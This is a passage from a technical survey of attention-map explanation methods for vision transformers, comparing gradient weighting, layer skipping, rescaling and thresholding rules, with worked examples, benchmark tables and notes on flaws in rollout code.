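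Weighting by length suppresses null sinks but leaves broadcast sinks as bright as before. Keeping a broadcast sink is not strictly an error, because it contributes to the output, but its contribution hardly changes between images and so explains little about any one of them. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* equates high-norm patches in vision transformers with the low-value sinks of language models, while *Beyond the Sink Interpretation* (2026) treats these patches as a separate kind of token. The interventions by Fesser and colleagues support both views, for different sinks.

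The length of a contribution vector also does not capture its direction. Two long vectors can cancel each other out, or one can point in a direction that does not affect the classifier's output.

### Weighting by class gradients

Gradients bring in the class and the values together. Let $S$ be the model's score for a class and $g_i$ the gradient of $S$ with respect to one head's output for query $i$. That output is the weighted sum of the values, so

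$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial a_{ij}} = g_i \cdot v_j$$

The gradient is small for a token whose value vector is short or points in a direction that does not affect the class. It also depends on everything after the attention step, including later MLP blocks. But it describes the effect of raising one attention weight alone, whereas under softmax the other weights in the row must fall when one rises.

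The 2020 method by Chefer and colleagues combines these gradients with relevance scores, which it gets by distributing the class score backwards through the network under fixed rules. It discards negative contributions and carries the rest through the layers, which gives a separate map for each class. Their simpler 2021 method multiplies the attention weights by their gradients directly and still combines layers by matrix multiplication. Later papers call it CheferCAM or GenAtt.

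*GMAR* (Jo, Jang and Park, 2025) uses gradients only to weight the heads within a rollout. Each head's weight is the total size of its gradients, ignoring sign, so a head that strongly lowers the class score counts as much as one that strongly raises it. The method was tested with a ViT-L/16 on small photographs from Tiny-ImageNet, using deletion and insertion, which remove or add the highest-ranked pixels first and track the class probability. On deletion, where lower is better, GMAR's best score was 10.62, compared with 12.17 for plain rollout. On insertion, where higher is better, the score improved only from 11.97 to 12.16. Grad-CAM, a gradient method from convolutional networks, was better than GMAR on deletion (10.09) and worse on insertion (10.75).

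Multiplying weights by gradients does not always remove a sink. In the worked example, suppose the gradient is 1 for object patches, 0.1 for background patches and 0.01 for the outlier. The outlier's weight is so large that its product with the gradient still reaches 54% of the colour range.

### Skipping early layers and adding the rest

Mehri, Fayyaz and colleagues (2024) argue in *SkipPLUS* that multiplying maps across layers is itself a weakness. Several methods replace the attention matrix with a more elaborate map of each layer, and the product of these maps can be almost all zeros. ALTI, one of these methods, did worse than random maps on ViT-Base for this reason, but it was competitive on a larger model, EVA Large. The problem does not apply in the same way to plain attention rollout, because the rows of a rollout map always sum to 1.

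Their remedy, PLUS, runs an existing method several times, each time on the part of the network from a later layer onwards, and adds the maps. SkipPLUS uses only the starting points in the second half:

$$E = \sum_{\ell=m}^{L-1} M(f_\ell, x_\ell), \qquad m = \lceil L/2 \rceil$$

Layers are numbered from 0. $M$ is the method, $f_\ell$ is the network from layer $\ell$ to the end, and $x_\ell$ is the set of tokens that enter layer $\ell$. In a model with 12 layers, SkipPLUS sums six maps. Each includes the last layer, so later layers have more influence.

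The tests covered EVA Large, a ViT-Base with 8-pixel patches and a ViT-Base trained on bone X-rays, using 5,000 ImageNet images and 2,000 X-rays. Masked patches were removed from the input rather than painted over. Adding layers improved attention maps and the other text-derived methods on all measures. The best combination was SkipPLUS with DecompX, which splits each token's vector into contributions from the input tokens. It led every comparison except insertion on EVA Large, where another method using PLUS did about as well.

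However, skipping layers produces a map that assigns importance to tokens in the middle of the network, so the map can be cleaner but less directly related to the pixels. The X-ray test also used images from the training set, so it does not show how well the maps explain predictions for new patients.

Ali, Raza and colleagues (2026), in *FocusViT*, choose the starting layer from data. They multiply each head's attention weights by their gradients, set negative products to zero and weight the heads by gradient size. They then add the layers from a starting point that gives the best insertion or deletion score on a validation set:

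$$C_\ell = \sum_h w_h\,\text{ReLU}\left(A_{\ell,h} \odot \nabla A_{\ell,h}\right), \qquad E = \sum_{\ell \ge m^*} C_\ell$$

The symbol $\odot$ denotes entry-by-entry multiplication, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so the sign of the gradient determines which attention the formula keeps. FocusViT defines the gradient as that of the loss, and with an ordinary classification loss the formula would keep the attention that makes the prediction worse. Elsewhere the paper refers to gradients of the class score, which would give the intended map, so anyone who implements the method should check the sign.

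Ali and colleagues fine-tuned a ViT-Base on five image collections and measured how well each map's values correlated with the effect of changing the input.

| Images | Attention rollout | FocusViT |
|---|---|---|
| Flowers | 0.022 | 0.035 |
| Dogs | 0 | 0.034 |
| Indoor scenes | 0.046 | 0.050 |
| Caltech objects | 0.015 | 0.156 |
| Pets | 0.024 | 0.064 |

FocusViT had the highest correlation in all five, including when compared with Grad-CAM and three other methods. It was about 12% slower than rollout. But a correlation of 0.05 is close to zero, so these results only weakly support any of the maps. Ali and colleagues did not compare FocusViT with SkipPLUS, so it is unclear whether choosing the layer from data is better than starting in the middle.

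### Gradients without attention weights

Bousselham, Boggust and colleagues (2024), in *LeGrad*, drop the attention weights from the map and use the gradients themselves. For each layer $\ell$, they average the token vectors after that layer, apply the final classifier to get a class score $s^\ell$, and compute

$$E_j^\ell = \frac{1}{h(n+1)}\sum_{\text{heads}}\sum_i \left(\frac{\partial s^\ell}{\partial a^\ell_{ij}}\right)^{+}$$

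where $h$ is the number of heads, $n$ the number of patches, and the plus sign means that negative gradients become zero. The final map is the average over layers after min-max scaling. With the invented gradients from the worked example, the object gets the brightest colour, the background 0.09 and the outlier 0.

The supplement to *LeGrad*, published with the 2025 conference version, reports that tokens acting as registers often have high attention weights but gradients close to zero, though it gives no numbers. If the finding holds generally, slightly changing the weight of a bright patch in an unweighted map may have almost no effect on the class score. The patch may still be necessary, as null sinks are, because a gradient does not capture the effect of removing it.

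Su and colleagues point out that in models with register tokens, the registers take over the role of the attention sink. A rollout can then assign most of its total to the registers, which don't correspond to any image patch.

Bousselham and colleagues tested the maps by hiding parts of 50,000 ImageNet images. The scores below are areas under the accuracy curve for the true class. A good map scores low when its brightest regions are hidden first and high when its darkest regions are hidden first.

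| Map | OpenCLIP ViT-B/16: brightest first / darkest first | ImageNet-trained ViT-B/16: brightest first / darkest first |
|---|---|---|
| Raw attention, last layer | 20.2 / 47.0 | 24.0 / 45.6 |
| Attention rollout | 23.0 / 44.4 | 20.1 / 53.1 |
| CheferCAM | 17.7 / 49.3 | 16.8 / 55.7 |
| LeGrad | 14.0 / 52.3 | 14.1 / 56.4 |

Rollout was better than raw attention on the ImageNet-trained model but worse on OpenCLIP, so combining all layers does not by itself improve the map. Both gradient methods beat both unweighted maps on each model. LeGrad's lead over the best alternatives was smaller than its lead over the unweighted maps. TextSpan, which compares image features with a text description, scored 14.3 and 52.8 on OpenCLIP.

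The methods differed much more at locating objects. On OpenImagesV7, a varied collection of photographs, LeGrad's overlap score with OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 was 48.4, compared with 8.8 for rollout and 0.9 for raw attention. But the test counted only points above half of the colour range as object. One outlier can push an entire object below that threshold, so some of the gap may come from how the maps were scaled rather than how they ranked the patches.

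Most of LeGrad's gain on the larger ViT-L/14 came from using the intermediate layers. When LeGrad used only the last layer's features and kept negative gradients, it scored 20.8 in the test that hides the brightest regions first, where lower is better. Removing negative gradients lowered the score to 20.0, using all layers lowered it to 16.8, and doing both lowered it to 15.2. ViT-B/16 did best in this test with fewer layers, which is consistent with the argument for leaving out early layers in smaller models.

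Gradients did not remove every background artefact. Bousselham and colleagues found that in SigLIP, a model trained on images and captions, every method they tested, including LeGrad, highlighted the same background regions whatever the text prompt. To remove these regions, they made a second map for the empty prompt "a photo of" and set the original map to zero wherever the second map exceeded 0.8.

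## Rescaling a map so that weaker patches become visible

Rescaling a map changes how attention weights are converted to colours but leaves the weights themselves unchanged. It is simpler than using gradients, which can remove a sink from the map but require a class score and a backward pass through the model. Rescaling can reveal an object that a linear scale hides, but it can also make negligible differences look important.

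### Six ways to scale the same row

The next table applies six scales to the worked example. Every scale puts ordinary background patches at 0. The table also adds a stray patch, which is a background patch with a score of 1 instead of 0. It holds only 0.16% of the weight, so a good map would leave it dark.

| Scale | Object patch | Outlier | Stray patch | What it preserves besides order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
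| Linear min-max | 0.017 | 1 | 0.002 | Proportions between differences in weight |
| Softmax at temperature 2 | 0.11 | 1 | 0.02 | A sum of 1, until the min-max step |
| Logarithm of the weights | 0.43 | 1 | 0.14 | Equal ratios appear as equal steps |
| Sigmoid of the scores | 0.91 | 1 | 0.46 | Nothing |
| Clipping at the 99th percentile | 1 | 1 | 0.09 | Proportions below the limit |
| Removing the outlier | 1 | blank | 0.09 | Proportions among the other patches |

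All six rescalings keep the patches in the same order, except that clipping gives the object and the outlier the same colour. Only dividing by the largest weight, without subtracting the smallest, preserves the ratios between weights. In the worked example, this gives the object a value of 0.018, almost the same as with min-max scaling.

A temperature of 2 reduces the ratio between an object patch's weight and a background patch's weight from 20 to its square root, about 4.5. The new weights still sum to 1, but the model never used them. Taking the square root of the original weights gives the same picture after min-max scaling.

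The logarithm of a weight is its score minus a term that is the same for the whole row:

$$\ln a_{ij} = s_{ij} - \ln \sum_k e^{s_{ik}}$$

Min-max scaling removes the shared term, so the logarithmic map is the same as a map of the raw scores, and the object has a value of 3/7, or about 0.43. Temperature maps approach the logarithmic map as the temperature rises, because $e^{s/\theta}$ is close to $1 + s/\theta$ when $\theta$ is large. Therefore, no temperature can raise the object's value above 3/7 in the worked example.

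A logarithmic map is sensitive to very low weights. If a single background patch had a score of −7, the object would move to 0.71 and the ordinary background to 0.5. *Normalization Matters in Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (2021) describes a similar problem in class maps, where extremely low values push everything else up after min-max scaling. Dividing by the maximum and ignoring negative values avoided the problem in those maps. For a logarithmic attention map, one can set the lower colour limit by hand.

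The sigmoid function turns each score into a number between 0 and 1 without regard to the other scores:

$$G(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

The curve maps the background to 0.5, the object to 0.953 and the outlier to 0.999. It is steep around 0 and almost flat above 4, so it compresses the gap between the object and the outlier. It also stretches small differences near 0, which puts the stray patch almost halfway up the colour range.

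Clipping sets every weight above a limit to that limit. It separates the object from the stray patch much better than the sigmoid does, but it works only if the percentile is low enough that all the outliers lie above it. With two outliers in the worked example, clipping at the 99th percentile puts the object at 0.26, and with three it has no effect. If all of the roughly six high-norm tokens per image in the largest DINOv2 model were bright, the limit would have to be at about the 97th percentile.

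Removing the outlier gives the clearest picture of the object but hides where most of the attention went. The removal should be justified by something besides the patch's brightness, such as a long token vector or a bright column in the attention matrix. Showing the removed patch in a separate colour, such as grey, lets readers see that the map leaves something out.

### When two maps can be compared

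Colours can't be compared between two maps that are scaled separately. In the comparison of mean, maximum and minimum, the second head has no outlier, and an object patch there has a weight of 0.035, about three times the 0.012 in the first head. With separate min-max scaling, its colour value rises from 0.017 to 1, a 57-fold increase. The same problem affects comparisons between images, classes, layers or versions of a model.

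Shared colour limits make maps of attention weights, or of their logarithms, comparable with one another. They don't do this for raw scores, because softmax depends only on differences within a row, so a score of 3 can give different weights in different rows. A raw-score map and a logarithmic map look the same only when each has its own limits. Percentile clipping, like min-max scaling, makes maps hard to compare because it sets the limit separately for each one.

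Brightening a map can also make it less useful for further processing. *Seg4Diff* (2025) used attention in an image-generating transformer to divide pictures into labelled regions. Softmax weights without further scaling scored 89.0 on PASCAL VOC and 61.8 on a second benchmark. Min-max scaling lowered these results to 88.3 and 57.0. Raw attention scores with min-max scaling, which correspond to the logarithmic map, reached 85.2 and 53.5. These results come from a different kind of model, but they are a reason not to assume that softmax only destroys useful information.

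### Attention Guided CAM

*Attention Guided CAM* (Leem and Seo, 2024) combines a sigmoid with gradients to make a separate map for each class. This method, AG-CAM, produced the macaw heat maps in the QUEST paper. A class activation map (CAM) is a heat map of the regions that support a class. Grad-CAM, the best-known version, weights each feature map of a convolutional network by its average gradient.

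A vision transformer has no direct equivalent of those feature maps. Wall, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers*, list six places in a transformer layer that could supply the features, including the normalised tokens, the attention weights and the MLP output. They examined 175 papers that applied Grad-CAM or related methods to vision transformers and found that most do not fully explain how they adapted the method. Leem and Seo do state their choices:

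1. For each head and layer, take the class token's row of attention scores before softmax and apply the sigmoid to every score.
2. Compute the gradient of the class score with respect to the softmax weights in that row, and set negative gradients to zero.
3. Multiply the two, patch by patch.
4. Add the products from all heads and layers, drop the class token's own entry and arrange the rest as an image.

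In symbols, with $A_h^k$ for the row of scores in head $h$ of layer $k$ and $\alpha_h^{k,c}$ for the gradient for class $c$, the map is

$$L^c = \sum_k \sum_h G(A_h^k) \odot \text{ReLU}(\alpha_h^{k,c})$$

The sigmoid serves only to make the map. The model itself still uses softmax, so its predictions do not change.

The gradient follows the residual connection from the classifier back to each layer. Leem and Seo derive it by treating the attention step of every later layer as if it passed the class token on unchanged. This leaves out effects that reach the class score through later attention, such as when new information in the class token changes where it attends next.

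Leem and Seo justify the sigmoid by arguing that softmax causes "peak intensity": it amplifies the largest scores and suppresses medium ones, which leaves a bright point on a uniform background. Attention rollout and the relevance method of Chefer and colleagues both use softmax weights from many layers, so these peaks carry over into their maps.

Leem and Seo's argument is right about the amplification but explains less well why the peak is in the background. They attribute the peak to high scores between patches of similar brightness, but that would raise the scores of many background patches together. Research on attention sinks offers better explanations for a single outlier. The outlier also has the highest score before softmax, so the sigmoid reduces its lead over the other patches but still leaves it ranked first.

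The sigmoid can change the order of the patches by brightness when the method adds several heads. If the head from the worked example is added to the second head, which has no outlier, and all gradients are equal, softmax weights give the outlier a sum of 0.657 and an object patch 0.047. It would take about 20 heads like the second to make the object brighter than the outlier. With the sigmoid, one is enough, since the object patch's sum is 1.91 and the outlier's is 1.50. No head can add more than the gradient to any patch, so a few heads with a strong sink cannot dominate the total.

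### Results on ImageNet

Leem and Seo compared AG-CAM with rollout and the relevance method on the ImageNet validation images, using a ViT-Base with 14 by 14 patches. They enlarged each map to the size of the image, applied min-max scaling and counted everything above 0.5 as part of the object. They then measured the overlap between the predicted region and the annotated box using IoU, also called Jaccard similarity. They excluded images that the model had misclassified from this localisation test.

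The perturbation test removed pixels and tracked the probability of the correct class. Its score is the area between two curves, one for removing the least relevant pixels first and one for removing the most relevant first.

| Measure | Attention rollout | Relevance method | AG-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| IoU | 0.360 | 0.203 | 0.521 |
| Precision | 0.733 | 0.911 | 0.830 |
| Recall | 0.466 | 0.218 | 0.628 |
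| Perturbation score | 0.269 | 0.340 | 0.369 |

AG-CAM's IoU is more than twice that of the relevance method, but its perturbation score is only 8% higher. The relevance method has the highest precision and the lowest recall, so the regions it marks are mostly on the object but cover little of it. A map with one sharp peak on the object would produce this result, because few other patches would exceed half the colour range.

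In the worked example, the choice of scaling strongly affects such a test. With linear scaling, only the outlier exceeds 0.5, and the overlap with the object is 0. With the sigmoid, the object patches also exceed 0.5, and the overlap is 20/21, or 0.95, even though the order of the patches is the same in both maps. Much of AG-CAM's lead in IoU may therefore come from how it spreads values over the colour range.

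The method's lead in the perturbation test needs another explanation, since that test depends only on the order of the pixels. Both the gradients and the sum of sigmoids over heads can change that order. Leem and Seo did not test the sigmoid and the gradients separately, so their results do not show which produced the lead.

### Separating the effects of softening and gradients

*What Helps—and What Hurts* (Su and Luo, 2026) has the closest test of softening alone. Its method, BiCAM, multiplies attention weights, value vectors and gradients, then sums the results over the last 8 of 12 layers. It keeps negative contributions, so a map can also show what counts against a class. Before making the map, BiCAM softens the attention weights with a temperature $T$ that the model does not use. Su and Luo varied only this temperature in a ViT-B/16 on PASCAL VOC 2012.

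| Temperature | IoU | Perturbation score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.105 | 0.447 |
| 2 | 0.370 | 0.463 |
| 3 | 0.206 | 0.490 |

Raising the temperature from 1 to 2 more than tripled the IoU but increased the perturbation score by less than 4%. AG-CAM scored 0.356 and 0.427 on the same collection, so BiCAM without softening had a better perturbation score than AG-CAM but a far lower IoU. This suggests that softening matters much more for covering the object than for ranking the patches by their effect on the prediction. The evidence about AG-CAM is indirect because the two methods also differ in their layers and in how they treat negative contributions.

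The drop in IoU at a temperature of 3 is harder to explain. Su and Luo say this setting smooths the map too much. A blurred map should cover more of the object and its surroundings, but recall fell from 0.586 to 0.259 while precision rose from 0.610 to 0.679. Peaks in the gradients and values may instead have dominated the map because the attention was almost flat.

In *Grad-ECLIP*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) faced the same problem with CLIP, whose softmax attention they describe as extremely sparse. They replaced each patch's attention weight with its min-max scaled score (the logarithmic scale from the first table) and multiplied it by the gradients and value vectors. Without any attention term, the method did slightly worse in tests that delete or insert pixels, but still better than the other methods they compared. Most of the benefit in those tests therefore seems to come from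 the gradients and values.

AG-CAM also depends mostly on the gradients in the worked example, which uses invented gradients of 1 for the object, 0.1 for the background and 0.01 for the outlier. Its map has the object at 1, the background at 0.04 and the outlier at 0, almost the same as a map of the gradients alone. For scores above zero, the sigmoid lies between 0.5 and 1, so it can change the ratio between two patches' values by at most a factor of 2.

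Cui and Fan (2026), in *Debunking Grad-ECLIP*, consider softening the attention weights a flaw. A gradient measures how the output would change if a patch received more attention, so it can be large for a patch that the model barely used. Multiplying the gradient by the actual attention weight estimates the patch's contribution. Softening the weight makes the map depend more on how the output would respond to extra attention and less on the attention each patch received.

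Cui and Fan support this with CLIP models whose last layer they changed from many heads to one, as Grad-ECLIP does for its calculation. The change damaged the models, and in two examples the similarity between an image and its matching text fell from 29.1 to 17.6 and from 35.1 to 17.5, but Grad-ECLIP's maps still highlighted the right objects. They then adjusted the attention weights step by step to increase the similarity. Maps made from actual weights and gradients improved along with the models, while the softened attention term stayed the same.

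This is a reasonable objection to reading a softened map as a record of the model's attention. It applies less to AG-CAM, which leaves the heads unchanged. The objection does not show that softened maps rank patches badly, and the perturbation scores from Su and Luo suggest that they don't.

Cui and Fan found a further problem in Grad-ECLIP's algorithm, which scales queries and keys to length 1 before comparing them. For a query (1, 0) and keys (0.8, 0.6) and (1.414, 1.414), the original scores are 0.8 and 1.414, so the second patch gets more attention. After scaling, the scores are 0.8 and 0.707, so the first patch ranks higher. Scaling can make a sink less prominent if its weight comes from a long key, but the map no longer follows the model's own ranking.

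### Two weak points in the derivation of AG-CAM

Adding a constant to all scores in a row does not change the softmax output, but it does change the sigmoid output. Subtracting 5 from every score in the worked example leaves all attention weights and predictions unchanged but moves the object patches from 0.91 to 0.13 on the sigmoid scale. Subtracting 10 moves them to 0.018, almost the same as with linear scaling, because the sigmoid behaves like an exponential when scores are very negative.

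Such constants can occur in real models. Many vision transformers add the same learned bias vector $b$ to every key. A score then becomes

$$\frac{q_i \cdot (k_j + b)}{\sqrt{d}} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}} + \frac{q_i \cdot b}{\sqrt{d}}$$

The last term is the same for every patch, so softmax removes it and the bias $b$ gets no gradient from the training loss. Two models that differ only in $b$ would make the same predictions for every image but could produce different AG-CAM maps.

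The constant can even change which patch is brightest. In the sum of two heads with equal gradients, the object patch had a value of 1.91 and the outlier 1.50. Subtracting 5 from all scores in both heads changes these values to 0.24 for the object patch and 0.89 for the outlier. Grad-ECLIP's min-max step avoids this problem by removing any constant before the scores enter the map.

The softmax in the final classifier, which turns class scores into probabilities and has no part in attention, causes a related problem for class maps. Oh and Noh (2025), in *Beyond Softmax*, point out that adding a constant to a feature's weight for every class leaves the probabilities unchanged but can strengthen, weaken or even reverse the feature's contribution to a class map. They train a separate classifier with sigmoid outputs to make the maps and keep the original for predictions. They tested this only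 on convolutional networks, with mixed results for Grad-CAM. The share of correctly located objects rose from 49.0% to 59.4% in VGG-16 but fell from 55.3% to 53.6% in ResNet-50. Their method would not make a sparse attention map less sparse.

The second weak point of AG-CAM is its gradient. The map multiplies sigmoid values by gradients with respect to softmax weights. Leem and Seo defend this mix by arguing that the gradients with respect to the sigmoid values would be nearly the same. For that they assume that, for every patch $j$,

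$$\frac{S_j(1-S_j)}{G_j(1-G_j)} \approx 1$$

where $S_j$ is the softmax value and $G_j$ the sigmoid value. In the worked example, this ratio is 0.002 for a background patch, 0.26 for an object patch and about 250 for the outlier. Even if all 196 patches had a score of 0, it would be 0.02. A ratio that was the same for all patches would do no harm within one head, because min-max scaling removes a common factor, but here it varies by a factor of 100,000.

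The derivation also ignores the effect of one patch's score on the weights of the others. The exact gradient with respect to a sigmoid value is

$$\alpha'_j = \frac{S_j}{G_j(1-G_j)}\left(\alpha_j - \sum_k S_k \alpha_k\right)$$

The sum is the weighted average of all gradients in the row. With the invented gradients it is 0.26, so the exact gradients of the background and the outlier are negative. ReLU would set both to zero and leave only the object in the map. If the outlier's gradient were 1 instead, its exact gradient would be about 2,700 times that of an object patch, and the map would show only the outlier. Leem and Seo's substitution avoids this kind of peak, as they intended. But it produces a different map than the exact gradient does, so the claim that the two are nearly equal cannot justify the method.

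The measured results do not depend on this derivation, because the perturbation test changes the image and records the model's predictions. Su and Luo's ImageNet figures for AG-CAM, rollout and the relevance method match the original ones to the fourth decimal, so they are probably not new measurements. Su and Luo also report perturbation scores that are not in the original paper, for PASCAL VOC images with two classes. On these images AG-CAM scored 0.427, the relevance method 0.403 and rollout 0.148, the same order as on ImageNet.

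## Choosing a threshold

A threshold turns an attention map into a mask that marks only some of the patches. A mask is easy to lay over a photograph or compare with an annotated object, but it doesn't show how the weight is divided among the marked patches. It also depends heavily on the rule used to set the threshold, so the same row of weights can give a mask of the object, of a single background patch, or of more than a third of the image.

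### Common rules

Five rules are common:

1. **Fixed cut.** Apply min-max scaling and keep every patch above a set value. The localisation tests of LeGrad and AG-CAM used 0.5.
2. **Top-k.** Keep the *k* patches with the largest weights.
3. **Cumulative mass.** Keep the fewest patches that together hold a given share of the weight.
4. **Mean plus K standard deviations.** Keep every patch whose weight is at least $\mu + K\sigma$, where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the weights.
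5. **Otsu's method.** Try every possible cut and take the one that gives the largest variance between the two groups of patches.

Caron and colleagues used the cumulative rule for the DINO masks and kept 60% of the weight, both in their pictures and in the comparison with annotated objects. The script that Hugging Face hosts applies the rule to each head separately. It sorts the patch weights from smallest to largest, divides them by their sum, and adds them up in that order. It keeps each patch at which the running total exceeds 1 minus the threshold. The threshold is thus the share of the weight to keep, and a value of 0.6 discards the weakest patches until the total passes 0.4.

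The next table shows the results of applying the five rules to the worked example. The middle column shows the results after removing the outlier and rescaling the other weights to sum to 1. The last column shows the results with the outlier kept and the weights softened with a temperature of 2.

| Rule | Original row | Outlier removed first | Softened first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Min-max scaling, cut at 0.5 | Outlier | All 20 object patches | Outlier |
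| Top 20 patches | Outlier and 19 object patches | All 20 object patches | Outlier and 19 object patches |
| 60% of the weight | Outlier | 18 object patches | Outlier, all 20 object patches and 56 background patches |
| Mean plus 1 standard deviation | Outlier | All 20 object patches | Outlier and all 20 object patches |
| Otsu's method | Outlier | All 20 object patches | Outlier |

The outlier alone satisfies the 60% rule, and it also determines the threshold in the fourth rule. The mean weight is 0.005 and the standard deviation is 0.047, almost all of which comes from the outlier. With K = 1, the threshold is 0.052, more than four times the weight of an object patch, and the object passes only if K is below 0.15. Without the outlier, the standard deviation falls to 0.010 and the threshold to 0.015. Each object patch then has a weight of 0.035, and any K from 0 to 2.9 gives a perfect mask.

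### The order of steps

The outlier has to be removed before the threshold is calculated. Calculating the threshold first and then deleting the outlier from the mask leaves the mask empty in four of the five cases.

The cumulative rule also depends on rescaling the weights to sum to 1 after removing the outlier. The remaining patches hold 34.5% of the original weight, so without rescaling, the running total would never pass 0.4 and the mask would be empty. The other four rules give the same mask either way.

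Softening the weights helps some rules and harms others. At a temperature of 2, the outlier no longer dominates the standard deviation, so the object passes the fourth rule. However, the background now holds 59% of the weight, and the cumulative rule must include 56 background patches to reach its target. Top-k is the only rule unaffected by such rescaling, because it depends only on how the patches rank by weight. But it always marks the same area, however large the object is and however even the weights are.

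Otsu's method divides the weights into two groups, but the worked example has three levels of weight. *Segment What It Can Draw* (2026), which uses an image generator to outline skin lesions, has a similar problem. Its maps can have high values on the lesion, middling values around it and low values elsewhere, and a two-group cut may merge the first two. The paper therefore uses three groups and keeps only the highest when that group is clearly separate. In the worked example this would again select the outlier, because the object is the middle group and a rule based only on the weights cannot determine which group is the object.

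The cumulative rule marks a larger area when attention is more spread out. It marks one patch in the worked example but 118 of 196 when all weights are equal. A mask that covers 60% of an image overlaps with most objects to some extent, which may be why even networks with random weights scored 21.8 in DINO's comparison of models with 8-pixel patches. Caron and colleagues report 23.7 after training with labels, only 1.9 points above random weights, and 44.7 with DINO.

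A poor mask can also come from the choice of query. Walmer and colleagues averaged the maps that had patches as queries, then applied the 60% rule to the average. In most models the resulting mask was about as good as the one from the class token's map, but in CLIP's final layer it overlapped with objects much more.

### The discard ratio in rollout code

Code for attention rollout often contains another threshold, the discard ratio, which is the fraction of attention weights, weakest first, that the code sets to zero in each layer before multiplying the layers together. *Explainability for Vision Transformers (in PyTorch)*, a collection of code for such maps, recommends discarding weights to remove noise and uses a ratio of 0.9 in its example. According to its documentation, which offers only example pictures as evidence, merging heads by the minimum, or by the maximum together with discarding,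 seems to work better than the mean.

OpenXAI Project's *AttentionRollout* also uses 0.9 by default. For each layer, its code takes these steps:

1. Merge the heads into one matrix, by default with the minimum.
2. Set the lowest 90% of all entries in that matrix to zero.
3. Mix the result half and half with the identity matrix.
4. Divide each row by its sum and multiply the matrix into the running product.

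The 90% applies to the whole matrix. With 197 tokens the matrix has 38,809 entries, and the code sets 34,928 of them to zero. About 20 entries per row remain on average, but a single row can keep far more or none.

The entries kept in the class token's row therefore depend on the other rows. In the worked example, if every query had the same weights as the class token, discarding the lowest 90% of entries would remove the whole background and keep about 93% of the object's entries. If the class token's weights stayed the same but all the other queries put a weight of 0.05 on each of 20 patches, those weights would rank above the object's 0.012, and only the outlier would be kept in the class token's row.

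The discard ratio does not remove the sink in either case. In the first case, only weaker patches lose weight, so the outlier's share of the remaining attention rises from 66% to about 73%, when it should fall.

The code doesn't protect the class token's attention scores from being discarded, although according to a comment it restores them. It saves only the class token's weight on itself, and in PyTorch this saved entry shares its memory with the matrix, so setting the matrix entry to zero changes the saved one too. The code also has no special handling for register tokens. It drops only the first token before it draws the map, so with four registers it would try to fit 200 values into a 14 by 14 grid and stop with an error.

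The code adds the identity matrix before dividing each row by its sum. Each row therefore sums to 1 again, but a row that keeps only 20% of its attention after merging and discarding becomes one sixth attention and five sixths identity, instead of half and half. A row that keeps nothing is treated as if its token attended only to itself. Adapted versions of this code need the `keepdim` setting in the division, because without it PyTorch divides the columns by the row sums.

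The order of multiplication is also worth checking. OpenXAI Project places each new matrix on the right of the product. If the matrices are supplied in layer order, this gives the reversed order, which raised a late sink's share from 1.8% to 82% in the earlier calculation.

Discarding entries from an attention map doesn't change the model, so a good-looking map isn't evidence of which connections the model needs. Kim and colleagues tested which connections mattered by blocking the entries inside the model and measuring its accuracy.

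### Filtering each head after rollout

Ayyar, Benois-Pineau and Zemmari (2025), in *There is More to Attention*, apply the threshold after rollout. They argue that averaging heads lets flat ones dilute those with a strong signal. Their method, RFEM, adapts a filter from earlier work on convolutional networks. It first computes a separate rollout $R_h$ for each head number $h$, with the identity matrix added in every layer:

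$$R_h = \prod_{\ell=1}^{L}\left(A_{\ell,h} + I\right)$$

It then reduces each rollout to ones and zeros:

$$M_h(i,j) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } R_h(i,j) \ge \mu_h + K\sigma_h \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The mean $\mu_h$ and standard deviation $\sigma_h$ come from all values in $R_h$, so every head has its own threshold. Finally, RFEM adds the filtered heads, each weighted by its largest value before filtering:

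$$E = \sum_h \max(R_h)\,M_h$$

The map is the class token's row of $E$. For a class-specific version, RFEM-Class, Ayyar and colleagues multiply each layer's attention weights by their gradients for the chosen class before adding the identity matrix. The formula keeps negative products, and two of them in successive layers can multiply to give a positive value.

RFEM computes rollout separately for each head, so it multiplies, for example, head 3 of one layer with head 3 of the next. But the model mixes the outputs of all heads after every layer, so heads with the same number have no special connection. Renumbering the heads of a layer, together with their parts of the mixing matrix, would leave every prediction unchanged but would generally change RFEM's map.

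The filter also assumes that rare, strong attention values mark important regions, but sinks are rare and strong too. In the worked example, the outlier lies 13.9 standard deviations above the mean, close to the maximum of about 14 possible among 196 values. The final sum makes the problem worse because a head's weight increases with its maximum, which is large when the head has a strong sink.

The two heads from the comparison of mean, maximum and minimum show the effect if we treat their rows as rollouts. With K = 1, the first head keeps only the outlier and gets a weight of 0.655, while the second keeps exactly the object and gets a weight of 0.035. In the combined map, the object lies at 0.053 of the colour range, slightly darker than in a plain average, where it would lie at 0.068. Without the weights, the object and the outlier would be equally bright.

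Bousselham and colleagues found that gradients are close to zero for tokens that act as registers, so RFEM-Class may suppress sinks that RFEM keeps. Ayyar and colleagues did not test this directly.

### Does the filter improve on rollout?

Ayyar and colleagues tested both versions with ViT-B/16 on two datasets. MexCulture has photographs of Mexican buildings in four classes, with records of where people looked for 284 of the photographs. SALICON's photographs often show several objects, and people pointed with a mouse instead of having their gaze recorded. The test used 1,000 SALICON images.

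The gaze AUC is the probability that a map gives a higher value to a pixel people looked at than to one they didn't, so 0.5 is chance and higher is better. Pixels in the top 5% of the gaze map count as looked at. The deletion AUC comes from the same kind of test used for GMAR, so lower is better. SAW is rollout with gradients but without the filter.

| Test | Rollout | RFEM | SAW | RFEM-Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
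| MexCulture, gaze AUC | 0.702 ± 0.192 | 0.773 ± 0.176 | 0.788 ± 0.124 | 0.807 ± 0.138 |
| MexCulture, deletion AUC | 0.345 ± 0.179 | 0.323 ± 0.169 | 0.296 ± 0.154 | 0.282 ± 0.147 |
| SALICON, gaze AUC | 0.57 ± 0.15 | 0.581 ± 0.12 | 0.56 ± 0.15 | 0.610 ± 0.11 |
| SALICON, deletion AUC | 0.324 ± 0.059 | 0.323 ± 0.058 | 0.323 ± 0.058 | 0.321 ± 0.057 |

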